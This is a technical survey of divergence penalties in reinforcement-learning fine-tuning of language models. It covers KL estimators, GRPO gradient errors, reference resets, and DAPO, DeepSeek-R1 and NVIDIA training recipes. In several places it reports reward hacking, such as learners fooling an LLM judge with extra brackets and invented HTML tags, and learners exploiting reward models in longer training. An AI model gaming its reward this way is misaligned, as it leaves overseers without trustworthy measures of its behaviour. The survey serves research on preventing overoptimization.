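Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on a small language model, raising its reward scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make them heavy-tailed. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. They used the same coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Their theoretical guarantee also excludes power-law tails such as 1/x³.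 Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, similarly add χ² regularization to DPO by changing one line, and prove that this reduces overoptimization.

These measures also restrict good answers that happen to be rare. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a million to 1% requires 0.08 nats of KL but 4.6 nats of Rényi divergence. Capping the ratio between the learner's and the reference's probabilities, which the online post suggests, has the same drawback. With a cap of 100, that answer's probability could not exceed one in 10,000. Limiting total variation distance (the amount of probability moved) is no safer than limiting KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely. Lambert reports that KL was still the most common choice in 2026.

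*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward, since a KL limit only restricts the damage that a bad reward can do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this by training against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states that the reference policy never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The method also needs a value for the correlation, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward.

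## How training code estimates the divergence

A divergence budget is only as accurate as the measurement of the divergence. When a robot policy chooses actions from a Gaussian, its divergence from a Gaussian prior has an exact formula. Language models have no such formula for whole answers, and even the 24-token continuations in the GPT-2 experiments had about 10^113 possible versions, too many to sum over. Training code therefore samples answers from the learner and estimates the divergence from the ratio of their probabilities under the learner and the reference. Depending on how a few lines of code do this, the same penalty coefficient β can restrain the learner strongly, weakly or not at all.

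### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are now standard. For a sample y drawn from the learner, let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

k1 is the log ratio from the GPT-2 penalty. It is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the KL divergence, but single values can be negative. k3 adds u − 1, which averages to zero because the reference's probabilities sum to one. It is therefore also unbiased, and it is never negative. k2 is biased, but only slightly when the two policies are close.

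Suppose the next token can be A or B. The reference gives each 50%, and the learner gives A 80%. The true divergence is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

The difference in noise between k1 and k3 is largest at small divergences. For two Gaussians 0.005 nats apart, Schulman found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, and that of k3 was 1.42 times. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true divergence would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, k1 and k3 were nearly equally noisy, and k2 overestimated the divergence by 25% on average.

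Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that k3 can be much less accurate than k1. They drew samples from a Gaussian one fifth as wide as the reference, where the true divergence was 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the k1 average was always within 1% of the true value, while the k3 average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 nats.

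This happens because k3 can depend heavily on rare samples. If the learner in the two-token example picks A 99.9% of the time, the true divergence is 0.69 nats. About nine in ten batches of 100 samples contain no B, and in those batches k3 averages 0.19. A controller with a target of 0.5 nats would then lower β when it should raise it.

### GRPO and the place of the penalty

k3 became common through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics problems. PPO usually needs a critic about as large as the policy to estimate advantages. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question, 64 in this case, and gives each one the advantage

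(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 16 of the 64 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and clipping limits each update as in PPO.

GRPO also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. In the GPT-2 experiments, the code subtracted β times k1 from the reward and treated the result as a fixed number, like any other reward. GRPO instead adds β times k3 to the loss, which training differentiates and minimises. *DeepSeekMath* describes k3 as an unbiased estimator, which is true of its value.

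### An unbiased value with a biased gradient

The penalty changes the policy through its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. Liu and colleagues derive the correct gradient by applying the product rule to the definition of KL divergence:

∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) (ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1)

The probabilities always sum to one, so the changes ∇π(y) sum to zero and the "+ 1" has no effect. Since ∇π = π ∇ln π, this leaves

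∇KL = E[k1 ∇ln π(y)]

A correct penalty therefore multiplies each sample's ∇ln π by k1. Putting k1 in the reward does this automatically, because policy-gradient methods multiply ∇ln π by the reward. With the penalty in the loss, the software differentiates the estimator itself:

∇k1 = ∇ln π, which averages to zero

∇k2 = k1 ∇ln π, which is correct

∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇ln π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π)

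When used in the loss, the unbiased estimator k1 gives no penalty, while the biased estimator k2 gives the correct one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating k3 reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, and that several open-source projects did this.

The value and the gradient can disagree because changing the policy changes both the estimate for any given sample and how often that sample occurs. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, and a penalty in the reward captures only the second. For k1, the first effect averages to zero, so a penalty in the reward is enough. For k3, both effects matter, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient.

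The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the log odds of A in the two-token example. The correct value is 0.22, and a positive number means the penalty pulls the learner back towards the reference.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| k3 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

Here, subtracting k3 from the reward moves the learner away from the reference. The penalty is largest for token B, which is already less likely under the learner than under the reference, so training makes B even less likely.

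The reversed divergence that GRPO penalises has a different optimum too. Tang and Munos give it as βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the first section's single decision, where the reference is right 10% of the time, a β of one third gives a 71% chance of a correct choice instead of 69%. But a β of one sixth gives 85% instead of 98%, because the reversed divergence heavily penalises eliminating even wrong answers if the reference often gives them.

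Using k3 in the loss penalizes outputs that are rare under the reference much too weakly. If the learner makes a token 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, the correct multiplier is 6.9, but the multiplier from k3 can never exceed 1. This is a serious weakness if the budget is meant to stop a learner from exploiting a flawed reward with unusual text.

### What happens in training

The choice between putting k3 in the loss and using the correct per-token gradient matters little while the learner stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a β of 0.001, and the two methods gave about the same reward at each divergence. They then trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one, so the learner started much further from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss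 made little progress.

Shah and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on competition mathematics with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several coefficients, probably because the term adds noise even though its average is zero. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

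Using k1 in the reward produced better models than using k3 in the loss. The table shows the average relative improvement at a β of 0.05.

| Model | Mathematics (two test sets) | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The gain was larger outside mathematics for one model and in mathematics for the other, so the results do not show that a correct gradient mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects. In a shorter run with Qwen, putting k3 in both places also beat putting it only in the loss. This suggests that the improvement came from the gradient rather than some other advantage of k1.

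Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a β of 0.5, more than ten times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, and averaged its scores on two groups of tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
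| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As the derivation predicts, using k1 in the loss had almost the same effect as using no penalty. k2 kept the learner closer to the reference than k3 did and scored slightly lower. At such a high β, a penalty that works properly mostly prevents learning. Both experiments compared estimators at the same β, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a better gradient from that of a stronger or weaker limit. Comparing runs at the same measured divergence would separate these effects.

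### Early tokens and group scores

The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice, but code that puts the penalty in the loss usually applies it to each token separately. This leaves out part of the gradient, even with k2, because an early token affects which tokens come later. If a first token has a log ratio of 0.1 but commits the learner to a passage whose log ratios add up to 10, the correct multiplier for that token is 10.1, but a separate loss on each token gives it only 0.1. This might explain why k2 in the loss did not show the advantage that k1 in the reward showed. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, gradients that included these later effects reduced the divergence faster than the best per-token version.

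Putting k1 in the reward includes the later effects, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it conflicts with GRPO's scoring. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the penalty changes. If all 64 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. Those differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to the coefficient β, so β cancels out, and a small coefficient pulls the learner back as strongly as a large one.

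Shah and colleagues avoided this because their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers without dividing by a standard deviation. Yao and colleagues solve it by calculating the group advantage from the original rewards, then subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the answer. In their main experiment on mathematical reasoning, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and the learner stayed closer to the reference than with the usual penalties in the loss.

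### Samples from an older policy

Generating answers is slow, so training code often makes several updates on one large batch. By the later updates, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. In the two-token example, suppose the learner now picks A 80% of the time, but the samples date from when it still matched the reference. The average of k1 over those samples is −0.22, though a KL divergence can't be negative, and the average of k3 is 0.34, about 76% too high.

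The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y). Here w is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and both averages return to 0.193. The clipped reward term in PPO and GRPO already contains this weight, so it also corrects a penalty placed in the reward. Liu and colleagues found that implementations with the penalty in the loss often omit the weight.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, adds the weight to k3 in the loss. The weight depends on the current policy, so the software differentiates it as well:

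∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇ln π + w (1 − u) ∇ln π = w k1 ∇ln π

The terms in u cancel, which leaves the correct multiplier, k1. The change therefore also fixes the reversed divergence, even on fresh samples, where w equals 1. DeepSeek's main concern was tokens to which the learner gave a much lower probability than the reference did. If the learner's probability is 1,000 times lower, the old multiplier is −999 and the corrected one is −6.9 times w. According to the report, the large multipliers caused noisy updates that degraded the model's text and made training unstable.

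This correction works one token at a time. It does not account for the fact that the older policy wrote the preceding text, and the gradient still omits each token's effect on later tokens. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, but these products vary enormously. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the product is about 21,000.

Shah and colleagues tested the usual approximations, k1 and k3, on delayed samples while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty.

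### Per token, per answer or averaged over length

An answer's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences, but code may instead report the average per token, also under the name "KL". The table compares a target of 10 nats per answer with one of 0.05 nats per token. These targets are equal only for answers of 200 tokens.

| Answer length | 10 nats per answer, as an average per token | 0.05 nats per token, as a total | Rarity under the reference that this total allows |
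|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 0.42 nats | 1.2 nats | 1 in 3 |
| 200 tokens | 0.05 nats | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.01 nats | 50 nats | 1 in 10^22 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.001 nats | 500 nats | 1 in 10^217 |

Suppose a problem requires one unusual step that the reference takes 1% of the time. Always taking it adds 4.6 nats to the divergence, however long the answer is. That exceeds what the per-token target allows for a 24-token answer, but a 10,000-token answer could include more than 100 such steps and stay within the target. The per-answer target allows long answers no more total divergence than short ones, even if they need many more unusual steps. It also allows less divergence per token if answers grow longer during training.

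Penalty coefficients have the same problem. For answers of the same length, GRPO's β roughly penalizes each nat of the total divergence, not the average per token. The formula divides each answer's penalty by the answer's length, but it divides the reward term by the length too. At a β of 0.04, a gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets about 25 nats of total divergence, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000.

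If code instead subtracts β times the average log ratio from the reward, the same gain offsets 25 nats for every token, which is practically no limit. The learner can also reduce its penalty by padding. If an answer has 20 nats of divergence over 200 tokens, adding 200 tokens of the reference's usual phrasing halves the average without changing the total.

Code also has to combine answers of different lengths. GRPO averages within each answer first, so every answer counts equally. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so longer answers count for more. It used no KL penalty, but the same choice arises when code measures divergence. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens at 0.2 nats per token and another has 900 at 0.02. Averaging by answer gives 0.11 nats per token, while pooling the tokens gives 0.038. With a target of 0.05,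 a controller would raise β under the first method and lower it under the second.

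## Reasoning models: weakening, removing or renewing the reference

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead of a model of human preferences. The check might compare the learner's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the learner's code on test cases. DeepSeek and others have used such rewards to train reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Most of these projects weakened or dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and some renewed the reference during training.

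### When a program checks the answer

When the reward is a learned model, the KL penalty keeps the learner among texts that the model can score reliably. When the reward is a rule that compares two numbers, this reason for a penalty largely disappears, because the rule works as well on strange text as on ordinary text.

The KL penalty also restricts learning more in reasoning models. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of checking its work at each of 100 points in a long solution, and the best policy always checks. Each check adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of about 230 nats. Under the 10-nat target used to train GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations, the policy could be certain to check at only about four of the 100 points.

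In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used both kinds of reward to train two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one version, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the learner's reasoning, its answer and the correct solution, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

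| Model size | Reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty hurt or made little difference under the rule, but it helped under the judge. Without it, learners learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than it started. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05 throughout and did not tune it for this task, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm under the rule.

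A rule can still reward the wrong thing over a whole training run. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a learner trained without a KL penalty improved on every group of questions for 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. These changes are small, and the study did not test a KL penalty on this task.

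### DeepSeek-R1: a weak penalty and a moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The researchers started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and gave it no examples of how to reason. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen learners exploit such models in large training runs. After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

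The penalty coefficient was 0.001, and a copy of the current learner replaced the reference every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues used the same two settings in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, a later model with more readable output. They explain that a learner can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that renewing the reference balances exploration against training stability.

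At this coefficient, a reward gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for roughly 1,000 nats of KL divergence. That is a hundred times the target used for GPT-2 on sentiment, but R1-Zero's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Over a 10,000-token answer, 1,000 nats average 0.1 nats per token, less than GPT-2's 0.42.

It also mattered whether the KL penalty was applied to the reward or to the loss. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. At 0.05 nats per token, lengthening an answer from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 450 nats. With a β of 0.001, that subtracts 0.45 from the 1 point awarded for a correct answer. Guo and colleagues warn that this could stop answers from getting longer. GRPO applies a per-token penalty in the loss that ignores each token's effect on later tokens, which in this setting removes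 a pressure towards short reasoning.

Such a weak penalty did little to preserve qualities that the reward didn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. That reward slightly lowered performance. A stronger penalty might have kept the language consistent too, but it would have restrained every other change.

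R1's last stage also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that the learner exploited them if trained on them for longer. This limit was a form of early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found equivalent to a KL penalty.

### DAPO: no reference at all

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL term in *DAPO* (2025), a training system with public code and data. They argue that training on human preferences aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it too far from the original, but that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

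The argument shows that a tight limit would obstruct learning, but not that a weak one would, and R1-Zero had moved a long way with a penalty in place. The experiments don't settle the question either, because removing the penalty was not one of the changes tested. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary GRPO scored 30% on AIME. The researchers then added one change at a time until they reached 50%, which was three points above DeepSeek's result with the same starting model and took half as many steps.

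They designed the reward carefully instead. A correct answer earned 1 and any other answer −1. To make checking reliable, they had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

Without a KL penalty, something else has to keep the policy's answers varied. If all the answers in a GRPO group are alike, they earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. The researchers saw this beginning to happen in their first runs, as the policy's entropy fell quickly, and they blamed the clipping rule. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%.

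To keep entropy from falling, Clip-Higher raises the limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. If clipping were a strict cap, a token's probability would need 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Entropy stayed higher with this change, and the AIME score rose from 36% to 38%. Clip-Higher thus served one of the purposes that Ziegler and colleagues had given for the KL penalty, which was to maintain entropy.

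Dropping the reference also saves memory, because the computer no longer has to hold a second model. The *Aryabhata 2* (2026) project, which trained a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the reference solely because the learner and the reference together did not fit on its two processors.

### Scaling Up RL: keeping the penalty to sustain variety

Four months after DAPO, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argued in *Scaling Up RL* for keeping a small KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value, and also used Clip-Higher with an upper limit of 40%.

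They accept that a model that has only been pretrained may need to move far from its reference. Their model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so moving far risked losing more. They argue that for such a model, a KL penalty keeps training stable, sustains entropy and makes the learner less likely to learn accidental features of the reward.

One experiment compared entropy under four versions of GRPO: one with no safeguard, one with the KL penalty, one with Clip-Higher, and one with an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell too low. Entropy dropped sharply in the first version. The other three all reduced the drop to some degree, though the bonus needed careful tuning. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with Clip-Higher, but the experiment had no run with both, so it doesn't show whether the penalty adds anything once Clip-Higher is in use.

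A fixed reference caused problems later in training. The NVIDIA team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so the learner changed less and less. When they simply extended the first run, scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply. At other times, progress stalled and the measured divergence suddenly jumped.

The team used the k3 estimator in the loss, which may have contributed to the jumps because k3 produces very large updates when a token's probability falls far below its reference value. When the probability is a ten-thousandth of that value, the gradient multiplier is −9,999. Even with a β of 0.0001, the penalty then pushes the token's probability up as strongly as a reward one standard deviation above average would.

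The team responded with hard resets, which replaced the reference with a recent copy of the learner and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. The second of eight training runs used the same settings as the first, and scores began to rise again after the reset. This is the clearest evidence that resets helped, though the improvement could have come from the new reference, the cleared optimizer memory or both. Between later runs, the team also added data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of answers per question and allowed longer answers.

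The finished model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% at following instructions. The paper gives slightly higher figures for some of these elsewhere. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. These gains come from the complete recipe, and the team did not train a full-length version without the penalty or without resets.

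### Which choice prevails

DeepSeek later moved away from a single coefficient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, but it gives no figures. The claim fits the GSM8K results, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on several kinds of reward at once, with rules scoring the reasoning tasks and a language model scoring general requests against a list of criteria.

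| Project | Starting model | Penalty and reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained only | β of 0.001, new reference every 400 steps |
| DAPO | Pretrained only | No penalty and no reference |
| Scaling Up RL | Already trained on reasoning examples | β of 0.0001, new reference when progress stalled |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trained on answers from specialist models | Strength differs by subject, weak or zero for mathematics |

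Ackermann and colleagues observe that by 2026 most published work with verifiable rewards had dropped the penalty. They list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without it, and Kimi K2 as an exception. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long answers, follows DAPO in leaving it out. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0, so the presence of the term in a formula doesn't show that the penalty was used. These examples cover only models whose makers publish their methods, and the DAPO researchers complained that OpenAI had concealed key details of how it trained o1, an early reasoning model.

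Projects without a reference usually still limit each update. DAPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 both use clipping, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also ignores wrong answers if the learner has changed too much since writing them. A KL term can also limit updates. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained with GRPO from random weights got worse over time when the reward came only at the end and there was no KL term. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.04, measured from the policy that had written the latest batch, fixed this.

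That penalty is a trust region, not a limit on total movement. DeepSeek's reference, renewed every 400 steps, lies between the two.

### How small allowances add up

A reference reset works as follows:

1. Training begins with the learner and the reference identical, so the divergence and the penalty are both zero.
2. The learner moves towards higher reward. As it moves, each further gain requires more divergence, until the penalty cancels the gain and progress stops.
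3. A copy of the learner becomes the new reference. The measured divergence drops to zero, although the learner itself has not changed.
4. Nothing now opposes the reward, so the learner moves again until a new balance stops it.

The first section's formula shows where this leads. If the first stage converges, it gives

π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β)

The second stage uses π₁ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again:

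π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β)

After k stages the factor is exp(kr/β), which equals exp(r/(β/k)). So k converged stages at β produce the same policy as one stage at β/k with the original reference.

The next table applies this to the single decision from the first section, where the reference policy is correct 10% of the time and a correct choice has a reward of 1. Every stage uses a β of 1.

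| Stages | Matching β without resets | Chance of a correct choice | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 2 | 1/2 | 45% | 0.12 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 3 | 1/3 | 69% | 0.12 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 4 | 1/4 | 86% | 0.08 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 5 | 1/5 | 94% | 0.04 nats | 2.0 nats |

A training log that records only the penalty would never show more than 0.12 nats here, even though the learner moves 2 nats from where it started. Measuring the total movement requires keeping the original model and comparing the learner with it.

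R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with the reference reset every 400 steps, which makes 26 stages. If every stage had converged, the final policy would match that of a single stage with a β of about 0.00004. The actual constraint was probably somewhat stronger, since 400 steps may not be enough to converge. With regular resets, the length of training largely determines how far the learner can move.

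Resets also change which behavior the penalty preserves. If a learner has picked up a trick, such as adding HTML tags to please a judge, the next reference will use it too. Dropping the trick would then increase the divergence, while continuing to use it would not.

### Resets against a falling coefficient

Resetting the reference and lowering β on a matching schedule have the same optimum, so lowering β should work as well as resetting. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with a learned reward by training models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. They renewed the reference every 200 steps. In the comparison run, they kept the original reference and set the coefficient to β/i in stage i.

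In a test on one model, Pythia with 1 billion parameters, the falling coefficient did better than a constant one but worse than resets. Another test, on four models, compared resets with the best constant penalty found. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the learner's summaries to the reference summaries in the dataset.

| Model | Constant penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
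| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The closed form predicts that five stages at a β of 0.3 will match a run at a constant β of 0.06. After five resets, the two runs did have similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets, so the summaries had improved more.

Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so resetting the reference can give a different result from lowering the KL coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that learners exploit a reward model at sharp peaks, where a small change in the learner's weights makes the score fall steeply. In their runs, the gradient rose sharply at the start of each stage and then shrank, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the peaks became flatter and the reward model judged the learner's summaries more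 accurately. Resetting the reference at that point keeps the next stage close to this flatter region, whereas lowering the coefficient only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the learner can leave the region.

This explanation implies that stages should continue for a while after progress appears to stop. Longer stages did give better results, although 400-step stages took too much computing time for regular use. NVIDIA's team, by contrast, reset when scores stalled or fell, to free the learner from the penalty.

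The schedule was not an exact match because the study put its penalty in the loss, where the usual estimator reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence and changes the optimum. With this penalty, three stages at a β of 1 give a 75% chance of a correct choice in the example above, while a single stage at a β of one third gives 71%. This gap seems too small to explain the results for summaries.

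Resets helped less in the general instruction-following experiments described earlier. Models trained with resets had win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% at the three sizes, and only the smallest beat its counterpart trained with the ordinary penalty. The evidence that resets outperform a matching schedule therefore comes from one small model on one task, with a learned reward. Nobody has reported the same comparison for a reasoning model with a verifiable reward.

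Ackermann and colleagues also penalised large gradients directly, without a KL term or reference policy. This gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every GSM8K comparison above. With the judge, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% under the KL penalty.

### A reference that corrects the learner

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but uses it to correct the learner's answers. After the learner answers a question, the original model writes a corrected version, changing as little as possible. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training also makes the learner more likely to write it. If the original model repeats the answer or makes it worse, the correction has no effect. The learner can therefore move any distance from its starting point as long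 as the original model can't improve its answers.

Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on dialogue, scored by a learned reward, and on programming, scored by unit tests. Under a fixed KL penalty, the divergence soon levelled off and the reward stopped rising. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then collapsed as the divergence rose sharply. With the refiner, both the reward and the divergence kept rising. The setup made a collapse more likely, though, because they had raised the learning rate until even the penalised learner began to fail. They then adjusted its penalty until it was stable.

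They also trained a small Qwen programming model. Averaged over four tests, the original model scored 25.2%, a version trained with DAPO 29.3% and the refiner's version 33.0%. The refiner's gain over DAPO is therefore about 13%, and training took 48% longer. The paper gives the gain over DAPO as 30.8%, which is actually the gain over the original model. The DAPO version also used a KL coefficient of 0.01, although the published DAPO method has no KL term, so the experiment does not compare the refiner with training that uses no reference.

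The refiner both constrains the learner and gives it examples to imitate. In the programming tasks, the refiner was given the reward for each answer, and its corrections provided the learner with working programs. In one example, it fixed an indexing error and raised the reward from −0.3 to the maximum of 1. An ordinary penalty doesn't provide such examples, so some of the improvement may come from them.

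The rule for accepting corrections also depends on the reward. With reliable unit tests, the rule rejects bad corrections. With a flawed reward model, an answer that exploits the flaw may score higher than a genuine correction, and the method would then discard the correction. The refiner can repair broken text, but it offers little protection against overoptimization.

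## Arithmetic and mathematics: solutions that are rare under the reference

A divergence penalty has less to protect against when a program can check every answer, but it may still stop a model from learning correct answers that its reference policy seldom gives. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested this with addition.

### Adding longer numbers

The experiment used small language models, with 85 million parameters each, trained to add numbers of up to N digits. The models wrote out every step, copying the remaining digits of both numbers as lists in brackets. Reinforcement learning then trained them on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the models correctly added two numbers of the same length before reinforcement learning.

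| Longest numbers in pretraining | That length | One digit longer | Two digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | 98.9% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| 9 digits | 96.4% | 78.9% | 0.5% |
| 11 digits | 91.2% | 75.1% | 30.7% |
| 13 digits | 93.0% | 88.9% | 67.7% |

Failures on longer numbers usually began at a few critical tokens. In pretraining on numbers of up to seven digits, the bracket always closed by the seventh digit, but to copy an eight-digit number, the model had to write a comma there instead. Whenever it got such a token wrong, its final answer was wrong too. The model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

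An ordinary KL penalty applies the same coefficient at every token. Vassoyan and colleagues weight each token's penalty by the reference's confidence:

E[J(s)^b ln (π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))], where J(s) = (H_max − H(s)) / H_max

H(s) is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, and H_max is its highest possible value. J is 1 when the reference is certain and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. For the seven-digit model, J was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than at others. The main experiment set the exponent b to 150, so a J of 0.87 gives a weight of less than a billionth and a J of 0.9995 gives a weight of 0.93. The penalty therefore almost vanishes at the critical tokens and stays nearly intact elsewhere.

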